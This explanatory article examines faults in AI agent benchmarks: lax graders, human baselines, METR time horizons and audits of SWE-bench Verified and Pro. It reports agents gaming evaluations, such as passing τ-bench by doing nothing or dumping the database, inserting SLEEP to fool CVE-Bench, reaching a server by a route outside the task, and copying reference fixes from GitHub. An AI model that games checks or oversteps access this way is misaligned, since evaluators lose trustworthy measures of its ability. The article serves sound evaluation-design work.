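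The corrected grader still rejects wrong answers. One agent passed all 39 tasks in the revised benchmark, so every task has at least one answer that passes, but GPT-5.4 in the team's own scaffold scored only 51.3%. Its failures included near misses, such as a task in which it calculated four values correctly but reported the wrong one.

A rule can also be so lenient that nothing fails it. In a separate study, Nadgir and colleagues had people reproduce published results with and without an agent. If a result did not match the paper, participants were instructed to run the code twice more and check whether "the reproduction value" fell within the prediction interval. If the interval is calculated from all three runs, as the wording suggests, each run will always fall inside it, because none of three values can be more than about 1.15 standard deviations from their mean and the interval extends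 almost five. The team presumably checked the paper's value instead, since they recorded one paper as having a result that did not match. Testing the rule on an obviously wrong result would have exposed the problem in the wording.

### GitTaskBench's thresholds

Many GitTaskBench tasks have no single right output. For example, two people can colour the same old photograph differently and both do it well. Ni and colleagues therefore measure properties of the output and set a threshold for each, drawing on standards that developers in the field recognise. The table gives some of their published rules, each with an output it might wrongly pass or fail.

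| Task | Rule for passing | Output the rule may misjudge |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a video into comic style | Average SSIM between input and output frames of at least 0.7, and FID of at most 400 | An unchanged copy of the video may pass |
| Convert an Excel workbook to JSON | Similarity of at least 0.80 across all non-empty cells | A file that omits one of five equally large sheets may pass |
| Extract quotations from a website | F1 score of at least 0.95 | A list that omits nine quotations in 100 passes |
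| Extract three measures from skin-conductance data | All three columns match the expected file completely | Correct values with tiny numerical differences may fail |

SSIM measures how similar two images are in structure, and identical images get the maximum score of 1. FID measures the distance between two sets of images, so lower is better and identical sets score 0. An unchanged copy of the input video therefore meets the SSIM condition. If the grader also calculates FID against the input, the copy meets both conditions. Comparing the output with the input is a reasonable way to check that the agent kept the video's content, but the rule needs another condition to check that the style changed.

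Some of these thresholds may be meant to allow small errors. Whether a missing sheet is a small error depends on the instruction, and a user who asked for the whole workbook would probably not consider it one.

Whether an output passes can also depend on the exact threshold. For removing noise from a speech recording, the paper's overview requires a score of at least 1.5 on PESQ, a measure of perceived speech quality. Its explanation of the pass rate, which uses speech enhancement as an example, suggests 2.0 and a limit on noise. A recording that scored 1.7 would pass under the first rule but fail under the second.

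#### The image-colouring rule

One sample task is to colour an old street photo in bold colours using the software's "Artistic" mode. The output passes if its CIEDE2000 colour difference is at least 2.0 and its NIQE score is at most 7.0.

The CIEDE2000 formula measures how different two colours look to people. A value of 2.0 is a small but usually visible difference. The formula needs two images to compare, but the published rule specifies only the output. The other is probably the original photograph, because if it were a well-coloured reference, the rule would reject a perfect match and reward outputs that differed from it.

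NIQE estimates how natural an image looks without comparing it to a reference image, and lower scores are better. It normally uses only brightness, so it is a weak test of whether the colours are right.

A script that applied exactly this rule, using the original photograph for comparison, could pass several bad outputs:

- the original with an even brown or blue tint
- the original made noticeably brighter, since CIEDE2000 also counts differences in lightness
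- a photograph with green faces and a purple sky
- a clear photograph of a different street, if the script does not check the content

It would also pass a photo with pale colours, because neither measure tests whether the agent used the Artistic mode. It could fail good work, because a grainy original may still have a poor NIQE score after excellent colouring, and a foggy winter scene may need so little colour that the difference stays below 2.0.

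A builder could easily test the grader on these cases, for example by tinting the original and checking whether the grader passes it. The grader could catch the tint by requiring a variety of colours within the image, and the wrong street by comparing the output's outlines with the original's. Catching green faces would probably still require a person or an AI model to look at the picture.

#### The human check of the grader

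Ni and colleagues had experts perform the tasks, evaluate the results themselves, and compare their assessments with the grader's. This is a better check than running the grader on a single reference output, because the experts judge the results independently.

How informative the check is depends on which outputs the experts judged. If they judged only their own successful results, they tested whether the grader passes good outputs, but not whether it fails bad ones, such as a tinted photo. The description of the check does not give the number of outputs, the share that were wrong or the number of discrepancies.

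The benchmark has another set of human judgements that could help check the grader. To estimate the economic value of agents' work, five raters compared each output with the human-made reference and placed it on a scale from 0 (far below human) to 1 (as good or better). The level that most raters chose became the output's quality score. Comparing these scores with the grader's verdicts would identify possible grading errors. An output that passed but scored 0.25 may be a false pass, and one that failed but scored 1 may be a false failure.

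Failures over format deserve the same attention. In one sample record, the grader rejected the output of a speech task because its filename did not end in .txt. That failure is fair if the instruction asked for a .txt file, but otherwise a good text may have failed only because of its name.

### False passes in τ-bench and KernelBench

A grader that nobody has tested with an empty answer can pass an agent that does nothing. Zhu and colleagues found that an idle agent passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench by leaving the database unchanged, and 6% of the retail tasks.

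A second trick worked on tasks where the grader searched the agent's reply for a piece of text from the database. An agent passed these by printing the whole database, though no real customer would accept that reply or the one used in the first trick. The second trick let the agent pass a further 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the shop tasks.

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* lists τ-bench's acceptance of empty responses among errors that were "found and fixed", but does not say when or how it was fixed. Older τ-bench scores may therefore still count empty responses as passes. A good fix would require the agent to give some evidence that it had understood the request, such as by telling the customer that the ticket cannot be changed.

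KernelBench asks agents to write kernels, small programs that run on a GPU. Its grader runs each kernel on randomly generated inputs and compares the results with those of a trusted program. But it varied only the numbers in the inputs, not their dimensions or arrangement in memory, so a kernel that worked for one size of input could pass even if it failed for others.

Zhu and colleagues re-examined kernels from an earlier study and found that faults in KernelBench's tests had inflated the share counted as correct by about 31 percentage points. It is unclear whether KernelBench's developers have since fixed the tests, so anyone who cites a score should check which version of the grader produced it.

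Adding more random test inputs does not help if they are the wrong kind. Zhu and colleagues give the example of ReLU, a function that returns zero for every negative number and leaves positive numbers unchanged. If all the test inputs are negative, a kernel that always returns zero passes every test. Checking the grader with one near miss, a kernel deliberately written to return zero, would expose the fault.

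CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites. In one type of attack, the agent uses the command SLEEP to make a database pause and learns about its contents from the delay. The grader checked the database's log for the word SLEEP, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never paused. Zhu and colleagues found that this flaw had raised the measured success rate by 32.5 percentage points, and they corrected the check.

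Trial runs revealed another fault in CVE-Bench when agents kept passing one kind of attack. The agents could directly reach a server that they were supposed to reach only through the website, and closing that route lowered the success rate by 10 points. A task that every agent passes therefore deserves the same scrutiny that builders often give a task that every agent fails.

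## What a human baseline says about difficulty

Once a task works and its grader is sound, builders can use a human baseline to find out how hard it is. A human baseline measures how people perform on the task under stated conditions, so that agents' performance can be compared with theirs. As in a validation run, a person works through a repository with an instruction, but the task should stay unchanged because the aim is to record what happens rather than to find and repair faults.

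### What a baseline requires

Suppose ten newcomers attempt the PDF task, and three fail because the instruction doesn't name the output file. In a validation run, the builders would add the name and have someone try again. In a baseline, the result is seven out of ten, and it applies only to the version of the task they saw. If the builders then fix the instruction, they need new participants, because the first ten already know the report, the library and its error messages.

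A baseline for repository tasks therefore needs:

- participants who did not write, review or rehearse the tasks
- tasks that stay the same from the first attempt to the last
- a machine, network access, tools and a time limit that the builders fix in advance and keep close to what the agents get
- a count of every attempt, including the ones that people abandon

Participants also have to represent a group that readers care about. Ten students and ten senior engineers could produce very different baselines on the same tasks, though both would count as "human performance".

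Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines in *Position* and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm claims about differences between people and AI, although developers often describe models as "super-human". They used a checklist of their own recommendations for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines, which they based on research in measurement theory and AI evaluation.

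A reporting standard called STREAM covers the documentation side. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote it with advice from 23 experts for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, but consider much of it relevant to other fields. When a test has a human baseline, the standard requires the report to describe:

- who the participants were and how the evaluators recruited them
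- how well they performed, and how their test differed from the AI's
- how the evaluators elicited that performance

If there is no baseline, the report should explain why one was not appropriate or feasible and offer another point of comparison. STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a developer could meet every item with a single badly chosen participant, though readers could at least see the problem.

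### Why "100% against 48%" is not a gap

In the original 2025 experiments on GitTaskBench, the best agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the OpenHands scaffold, passed 48.15% of the tasks. In September 2025, Ni and colleagues reported a new record of 62.96% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a system called RepoMaster. Both models are far behind the leading ones of late 2026, so neither score measures what agents can do now.

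The 52-point gap between the experts' 100% and the agents' 48% does not measure how much better people were at the tasks. Tasks were admitted only if the experts solved them, so the experts' score had to be 100%, whereas every agent failure counted.

The agents' scores also depended heavily on settings. The full results that Ni and colleagues give for GPT-4o in OpenHands cover four time limits for each step:

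| Limit per step | Output in an acceptable format | Task passed |
|---|---|---|
| 120 seconds | 18.52% | 12.96% |
| 600 seconds | 21.30% | 14.82% |
| 1,200 seconds | 46.30% | 35.19% |
| 1,800 seconds | 50.00% | 35.19% |

Raising the time limit from 600 to 1,200 seconds more than doubled GPT-4o's pass rate on the same tasks, matching Gemini 2.5 Pro's score at 600 seconds. The main comparison of models used the 600-second limit. The experiments do not show how Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have done with 1,200 seconds, so its score of 48.15% applies to only one configuration.

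OpenHands did not strictly enforce its step limit, and an attempt with a limit of 30 could leave more than 70 event files. Anyone who wanted to give human participants the same limits as the agents would first have to work out what those limits were in practice.

Environment setup also affects the comparison, because it caused about 65% of failures across the agents, and an expert who started with the right libraries would not have faced those problems. If the same share applied to the best agent, setup would explain about 34 of its 52 points of failure. Fixing setup would not turn all 34 points into passes, since an agent that gets past installation can still fail later.

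A real human baseline for GitTaskBench would be feasible. Based on the published times, one person would need about 24 hours to work through all 18 repositories, so four attempts at each would take about 96 hours, plus extra time for people who get stuck. That is far less than the 650 hours that Muttakin and colleagues spent on their replication packages.

### What the reproduction times measure

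As one indication of difficulty, Ni and colleagues list the approximate time a computer science PhD student needs to understand each repository and use it for its tasks. The times range from half an hour to three hours, with a mean of 1.34 hours.

The paper's main text gives an average of 1.34 hours per task, but 1.34 hours is also the mean of the 18 times in the appendix, which are listed per repository. If each of those times covers all of a repository's tasks, the total of about 24 hours averages only 27 minutes for each of the 54 tasks.

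Human time per task is hard to compare with an agent's when several tasks share a repository. Suppose the repository takes an hour to install and understand, and each of its three tasks then takes ten minutes. A person finishes all three in 90 minutes, or 30 minutes per task. An agent that starts every task in a fresh container has to repeat that first hour, so the comparable human time is 70 minutes per task. Benchmark builders can avoid the ambiguity by timing setup and task work separately.

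The times are still useful for comparing repositories. They show that the amount of code is a poor guide to the work involved:

| Repository | What it does | Lines of code | Reproduction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faker | Generates artificial data | 351,420 | 0.50 hours |
| Eparse | Reads Excel workbooks | 1,872 | 0.83 hours |
| DeScratch | Removes scratches from photographs | 9,606 | 2.00 hours |
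| StyleTransfer | Changes the style of images | 747 | 2.17 hours |
| VideoPose3D | Estimates body positions from video | 3,503 | 3.00 hours |

Faker has about 470 times as much code as StyleTransfer but took less than a quarter of the time. Someone using Faker can call a few functions and ignore the rest, but a small repository built around an AI model may need particular weights, libraries and settings to run.

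The list gives one number per repository and no measure of spread. The three hours listed for VideoPose3D could mean that everyone took about three hours, or that one person took one hour and another took five.

### What one participant can support

*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) presents 136 tasks in which an agent writes or repairs the configuration that turns an application into a running service. For a human comparison, one practising junior engineer, who had not helped build the benchmark and could not see the grading material, attempted 25 of the tasks once each. The usual grader judged the results, and the comparison included failures.

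The engineer did not work alone, however. They directed Claude Sonnet 5 through Claude Code, with web search switched off. The comparison is therefore between a person with an AI model and the same model by itself. The pair solved 23 tasks and the model alone solved 18. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Model alone passed | Model alone failed |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer with model passed | 17 | 6 |
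| Engineer with model failed | 1 | 1 |

The 18 tasks on which both had the same result give no information about which did better. On the other seven, the engineer's side won six. If neither side had an advantage, each of the seven would be like a coin toss. Of the 2⁷ = 128 equally likely sequences, 16 give a split of 6–1 or 7–0 in either direction, so

p = 16/128 = 0.125

A difference at least this lopsided would arise by chance about one time in eight, so the result leans towards the engineer but is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With seven such tasks, only a 7–0 split would have been significant (p ≈ 0.016).

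More tasks would help with this problem. If another 25 tasks had produced the same pattern, the split would have been 12–2 and p about 0.013. But however many tasks one engineer attempts, the data can't show how much engineers differ, so they can't support a claim about engineers in general.

Ding and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not log the engineer's time and that Claude Code is a richer scaffold than the four-tool one the model used alone. The scaffold might account for the whole difference of 20 percentage points. On CORE-Bench, moving Claude Opus 4.5 from the benchmark's own scaffold to Claude Code added 36 percentage points. Running Claude Code on the same 25 tasks without the engineer would separate the scaffold's effect from the engineer's.

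One participant can still show that a particular task is possible. The engineer solved a task that all seven models in the main experiment had failed.

A human success can also hide a fault in the task. In a separate trial, the engineer solved a task whose instruction did not mention that the grader would fetch the finished container image from a registry, an online service that stores such images. Two Claude models had failed at that stage. Three of the seven models in the main experiment also solved the task, so it was possible despite the omission. But a builder who looked only at the engineer's result would have had no reason to correct the instruction.

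### Human time as a yardstick

A success rate is a coarse measure of difficulty, and completion time can distinguish tasks that have the same rate. If everyone passes two tasks, the rate is 100% for both, even if one takes five minutes and the other takes a day.

METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, built its best-known measure on this idea. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. It does not measure how long the agent works, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

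To calculate the horizon, METR first assigns each task a human time t. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, α reflects how capable the agent is, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon the left side is zero, which gives t = 2^(α/β).

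METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6 for its original tasks. At that value, every doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would have about a 35% chance of completing a four-hour task. It would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 24 minutes, so the reported horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate.

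### Whose times count

METR contracts professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as quickly as possible. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, reports that people typically made about four attempts at each task. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR lacked usable measurements, for example because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

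METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times and leaves out failed attempts. Suppose two people finish a task in two and eight hours, and a third gives up after ten. METR's estimate is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. If the third person would have succeeded after 12 hours, including that time would raise the mean to about 5.8 hours. Leaving out failures therefore tends to make difficult tasks look shorter, because slow people are more likely to give up.

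Ignoring failed human attempts lowers agents' scores, since an agent that solves a task might get credit for four hours of human work instead of 5.8. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that accounting for failed attempts raised agents' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

Human failures also call for caution. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reports that METR has played down its data on human success rates because participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks. If someone stops because the pay isn't worth another day's work, their failure shows little about how long the task takes. The post still argues for using the imperfect data, by comparing agents with the human success rate at each task length instead of requiring a fixed 50% or 80% throughout. People, like agents, fail more often on long tasks, so a fixed rate can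 hold agents to a higher standard than the humans met.

Recording why each person stopped would make both approaches more reliable. Participants who ran out of ideas, reached the time limit or had their container crash should each be counted differently.

### Familiarity with the code

How long a person takes on a task also depends on how well they already know the project. Participants in METR's study know little or nothing about the code they receive. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours, and expects someone who does similar work every day to be faster. An agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily replace eight hours of an experienced employee's work.

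For repository benchmarks, either a newcomer or a maintainer can be the right comparison. A newcomer faces roughly the same problem as an agent that has never used the repository. A maintainer who already has the software installed shows what an organisation would save by handing the job to an agent. In the fees that Ni and colleagues collected from freelance websites, for example, restoring an old photograph costs about $10, although a PhD student took two hours to learn and use DeScratch. A freelancer who charges that little presumably has a working tool already and spends minutes on each picture.

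Researchers who report a human baseline should state whether participants had used the repository before and whether their times include installation. A maintainer might take ten minutes on a task that takes a newcomer two hours, and the average would be a poor estimate for either.

### How well human time predicts agents' results

The main advantage of human time is that people can interpret it. A score of 48% depends on which tasks the builders chose, and adding ten easy ones would raise it. A horizon of two hours means something outside the benchmark, and an agent's horizon can keep rising after it has passed all the short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian compare the horizon with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number but isn't tied to an outside unit.

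Their analysis also supports the assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI. They estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 models and compared it with the human time. Human time predicted difficulty well overall, but difficulty barely changed between two and 30 minutes. A model can therefore extend its horizon from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

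The time a task takes people can predict its difficulty for AI agents on average but still fail to predict results on individual tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nobody could have identified which group a two-hour task belonged to from its human completion time alone.

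The exact horizons are also less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler calculated that a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts every model's horizon by the same proportion. The doubling time could change if stronger participants attempted the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this. The horizons also depend on statistical choices. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

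Long tasks are the hardest to time. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more when it enlarged its task suite in January 2026. By May, METR was warning on its results page that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's latest revision appeared on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). It adds tasks with much longer estimated human times and more open-ended work, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The main strength of the original method was that someone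 had actually done the work, but extending the scale this far makes it depend more on experts' estimates.

Critics also question whether horizons on benchmark tasks carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's measure with figures from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are a good reason not to treat a horizon as the length of office job an agent can take over. They do not show that METR timed people wrongly, because they rest on extrapolation and the companies' work is much messier than METR's tasks. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance was substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when it was scored automatically.

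### Why people and agents find different tasks hard

A task that takes people a long time may be easy for an agent if most of the work is looking up unfamiliar functions, typing code and correcting it in small steps. METR attributes much of the agents' speed to writing code in one go and needing to look up less.

Other tasks are easier for people, who can wait for a slow download or tell at a glance that a coloured photograph has green faces. Work that requires judgment is also easier for people. In METR's November revision, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

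In GitTaskBench, what was hard for people was partly what was hard for agents. Agents did well on office documents, where the repositories took people between 0.5 and 0.83 hours, and worse on images, where most took over 1.5 hours. Installation may explain much of this, because image software often needs large model files and many dependencies, which slow people down and stop agents. The pattern could weaken if both people and agents started with the software installed. Speech tasks fit the pattern less well. GitTaskBench describes them as demanding for agents, yet SpeechBrain, one of the two speech repositories, took people only 0.83 hours.

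Experts' guesses about what agents will find hard can also be wrong. Ding and colleagues expected health monitoring to be the hardest area of FDE-Bench, because an alert has to go off during a fault and stay silent otherwise. But six of the seven models did at least as well on monitoring as on building containers, and seven of the ten tasks that no model solved involved a single container image.

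Builders who want to use human time as a measure of difficulty can first check whether agents fail more often on the tasks in their benchmark that take people longer. In its study of other domains, METR excluded a benchmark from the main analysis when doubling the task length raised the odds of failure by less than 28% (β below 0.25) for more than half of the models. METR considers such a link too weak for a time horizon to mean much. GitTaskBench's published times would allow a rough version of this test with 18 repositories, but the result would be uncertain because each has only one time.

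## What audits found in benchmarks that humans had validated

People checked every task in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro before release, and the developers of leading AI models reported scores on both. Later audits found faults in at least 16% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks.

Both follow the format of the original SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023 with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the agent a project's code and a GitHub issue (a bug report or feature request). The agent has to write a patch (a set of code changes) that resolves the issue, without seeing the tests used for grading. The reference solution is the patch that the project's developers accepted, and the tests come from the same project. Some tests fail before the fix and must pass after it. Others already pass and must still pass afterward, to check that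 the patch broke nothing else.

Developers write such tests to check their own fix, so the tests can depend on details that nobody else would know. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, the issue reports that a function ignores its "copy" option. The test requires a warning with the exact wording that the developers chose while discussing the fix, which an agent could hardly guess.

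### How OpenAI selected 500 tasks

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such tasks. OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the original benchmark. Its own engineers first labelled 50 tasks with particular care, and applicants had to pass a test based on them. Three developers then independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on two questions:

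- Does the issue leave out too much for the task to be fair?
- Could the tests reject valid solutions?

A rating of 2 or 3 meant that the task was unfit for use. OpenAI counted the most severe of the three ratings, so any one reviewer could exclude a task. Reviewers could also report other serious faults. At least one reviewer objected to the issue in 38.3% of the tasks and to the tests in 61.1%. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, which left about 540. It selected 500 of these, keeping as many as possible of those that would take a developer over an hour and choosing the rest at random.

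GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the validated set. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, most clearly among the easier ones, so the validated set's larger share of quick fixes can't explain the whole increase. This suggests that many of the tasks OpenAI removed had been impossible rather than hard.

The reviewers judged the tasks by reading them. The published procedure did not require anyone to write a fix from the issue alone and run the tests on it, whereas GitTaskBench's experts had to complete each task.

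### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI had engineers re-examine 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

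The auditors found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. In 26, the tests checked for features that the issue did not mention. The other seven had various problems.

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows how a test can require one way of writing a fix. Part of pylint draws diagrams of a program's structure, and the issue is a request for these diagrams to include type hints, the notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by name, but the issue doesn't mention that name. If an agent makes the diagrams work with a helper called something else, the import fails and the tests cannot run.

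In a task from SymPy, the algebra library, the tests check more than the issue describes. The function `nthroot_mod` finds solutions to equations of the form xⁿ = a mod p, and the issue reports that it misses the solution x = 0 when p divides a. The developers fixed this bug and two other issues in one set of changes, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the reported bug but failed the tests for the other two issues.

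### From 138 tasks to all 500

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, and a task that rejects correct work is much more likely to be in that group than a sound one. If the engineers were right about the 82 faulty tasks, at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty, even if the 362 unaudited tasks are all sound.

Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, had earlier made a lower estimate, that 5% to 10% of tasks were faulty. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave about 6% of the benchmark, and extending it to tasks that only one or two agents had solved gave 10%. This assumes that tasks solved by three or more agents had no faults. The research group Epoch AI still quotes the estimate on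 its *SWE-bench Verified* page but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI could have estimated the benchmark's overall fault rate, rather than only a minimum, by also auditing a random sample of the other 362 tasks. If engineers had checked 60 of them and found no faults, the 95% upper bound on the fault rate among the 362 would be 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%. That is at most 18 more faulty tasks, so the overall rate would be between 16% and 20%.

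*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) examined all 500 tasks. It had two AI models review each task's issue and tests, and flagged the task if both reported that a reasonable, correct fix could fail. This flagged 23% of the tasks. On tasks whose status was already known from human audits and agents' results, the method caught 89% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. At those rates, it would miss about as many faulty tasks as it wrongly flagged sound ones, so the true share of faulty tasks would be close to 23%.

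The share of tasks flagged also depends heavily on which tasks are examined. Aggarwal and Hu compared the flags with the results of the 30 best public submissions. The AI models flagged 85% of the tasks that no submission had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the submissions had solved.

To check the flags, Aggarwal and Hu had an AI model loosen the tests of flagged tasks, then regraded 2,186 failed patches, of which 61% passed. Looser tests let more patches through even when the original tests are fair, so Aggarwal and Hu also made the model loosen the tests of tasks that neither judge had flagged. On those tasks, 29% of the failed patches passed. If every newly passing patch were correct, the scores of the 30 submissions would rise by up to 12 percentage points, but some of the patches are probably wrong.

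### SWE-bench Pro and the withdrawn recommendation

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The data company Scale AI had released that benchmark in September 2025, with 731 public tasks and 1,134 private ones. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes several human checks meant to prevent the faults of earlier benchmarks. Engineers built each environment by hand. People rewrote the issues, adding a list of requirements and, where needed, the names of functions the tests would call. Reviewers dropped tests that were irrelevant or too broad, and the team ran the reference solution several times to find unstable tests.

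The day after OpenAI's recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 random tasks with help from Claude. One task came from flipt, a program for switching software features on and off. Its developers had made the "is not one of" operator behave like "is one of", and corrected it later. The benchmark used tests from before the correction, so an agent that implemented the operator properly would fail.

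OpenAI published its own audit in July 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. AI agents investigated each repository and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that in one OpenLibrary task, the instruction called for one space and the hidden test expected two.

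OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Both reviews covered only the 286 flagged tasks, so neither could reveal faults in the other 445.

### The benchmark team's repairs

In October 2026, a team from Scale AI and Reflection AI that included one of the original lead authors published a corrected version, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026). They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642. Together, the repaired and discarded tasks make up 66% of the original set, more than twice OpenAI's estimate.

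| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the grading setup or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instruction omits | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction gives away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests check too little or the wrong details | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The totals differ mainly because Dan and colleagues counted more kinds of change. Omitted requirements, contradictions and inadequate tests are closest to OpenAI's categories, and together they account for 190 tasks, or 26%. Many of the other repairs narrowed the set of tests the grader runs, which can prevent crashes on tasks that had often been graded correctly.

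The team's rule was to correct instructions but leave the hidden tests unchanged. If the tests were at fault, they usually discarded the task. After each change to an instruction, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a fix from the new text. The team kept the change only if that fix passed the tests. This check is stricter than the one used for SWE-bench Verified, because an engineer writing the code will run into a missing function name that a reader might overlook.

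In a task from vuls, a security scanner, the instruction led agents to report an application as "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". No agent configuration had passed the original version. Once the instruction mentioned removing the ".app" ending, all five systems tested on it passed.

The best system on the corrected set, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, solved 99.4% of the tasks, and every task was solved by at least one system.

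### A simple model of the score

The effect of faulty tasks on a score can be estimated with three numbers. Let p be the chance that an agent solves a sound task, b the share of tasks that reject correct work, and w the share that accept anything. The expected score is:

score = (1 − b − w)p + w

For SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI's engineers judged 34.1% of the tasks broken, and for 9.4% they most often chose tests that check too little. Taking w as 0.094 and b as the remaining 0.247, an agent that solves 90% of sound tasks would be expected to score

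0.659 × 0.9 + 0.094 ≈ 0.687

or about 69%. An agent that solves 60% of sound tasks would score 49%, so a real difference of 30 points would appear as one of 20.

The score equals p only when p = w / (b + w), which is about 28% here. Faulty tasks raise the scores of agents below that level and lower the scores of agents above it. When SWE-bench Pro was new and the best agents scored in the low 40s, the distortion was much smaller than it later became.

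Even a perfect agent could score no more than 1 − b, or 75.3%. Yet OpenAI reports that the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

### How agents scored above the ceiling

A score of 80.3% means that agents passed some of the tasks that the engineers judged to reject correct work, unless the engineers were wrong about many of them. If these tasks make up a share b of the benchmark and an agent passes a share q of them anyway, its score rises by bq. To reach 80.3%, an agent that passes all the other tasks would need a q of about 20%, and one that passes 90% of them would need about 47%.

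The model already includes weak tests as w, and they add at most nine points, so they can't explain a score above the ceiling. But an agent can still pass an unfair task in three ways.

An agent can pass an unfair test by guessing the missing requirement. A test that expects one particular error message unfairly rejects other wordings, but an agent that follows the style of the surrounding code may choose the same words as the developers. The 30 leading submissions passed an average of 31% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged, and 88% of the others. If agents also passed 31% of the unfair tasks in SWE-bench Pro, they would have to solve about 96% of the sound ones to score 80.3%.

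An agent can also reproduce a solution from its training data. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company's auditors considered almost impossible. One of these tasks, from the web framework Django, required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not clearly specify. The model's reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

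An agent with internet access can also copy the solution. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them, a drop of 114 tasks, or nearly 16% of the benchmark. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models copied fixes from the projects' stored change history.

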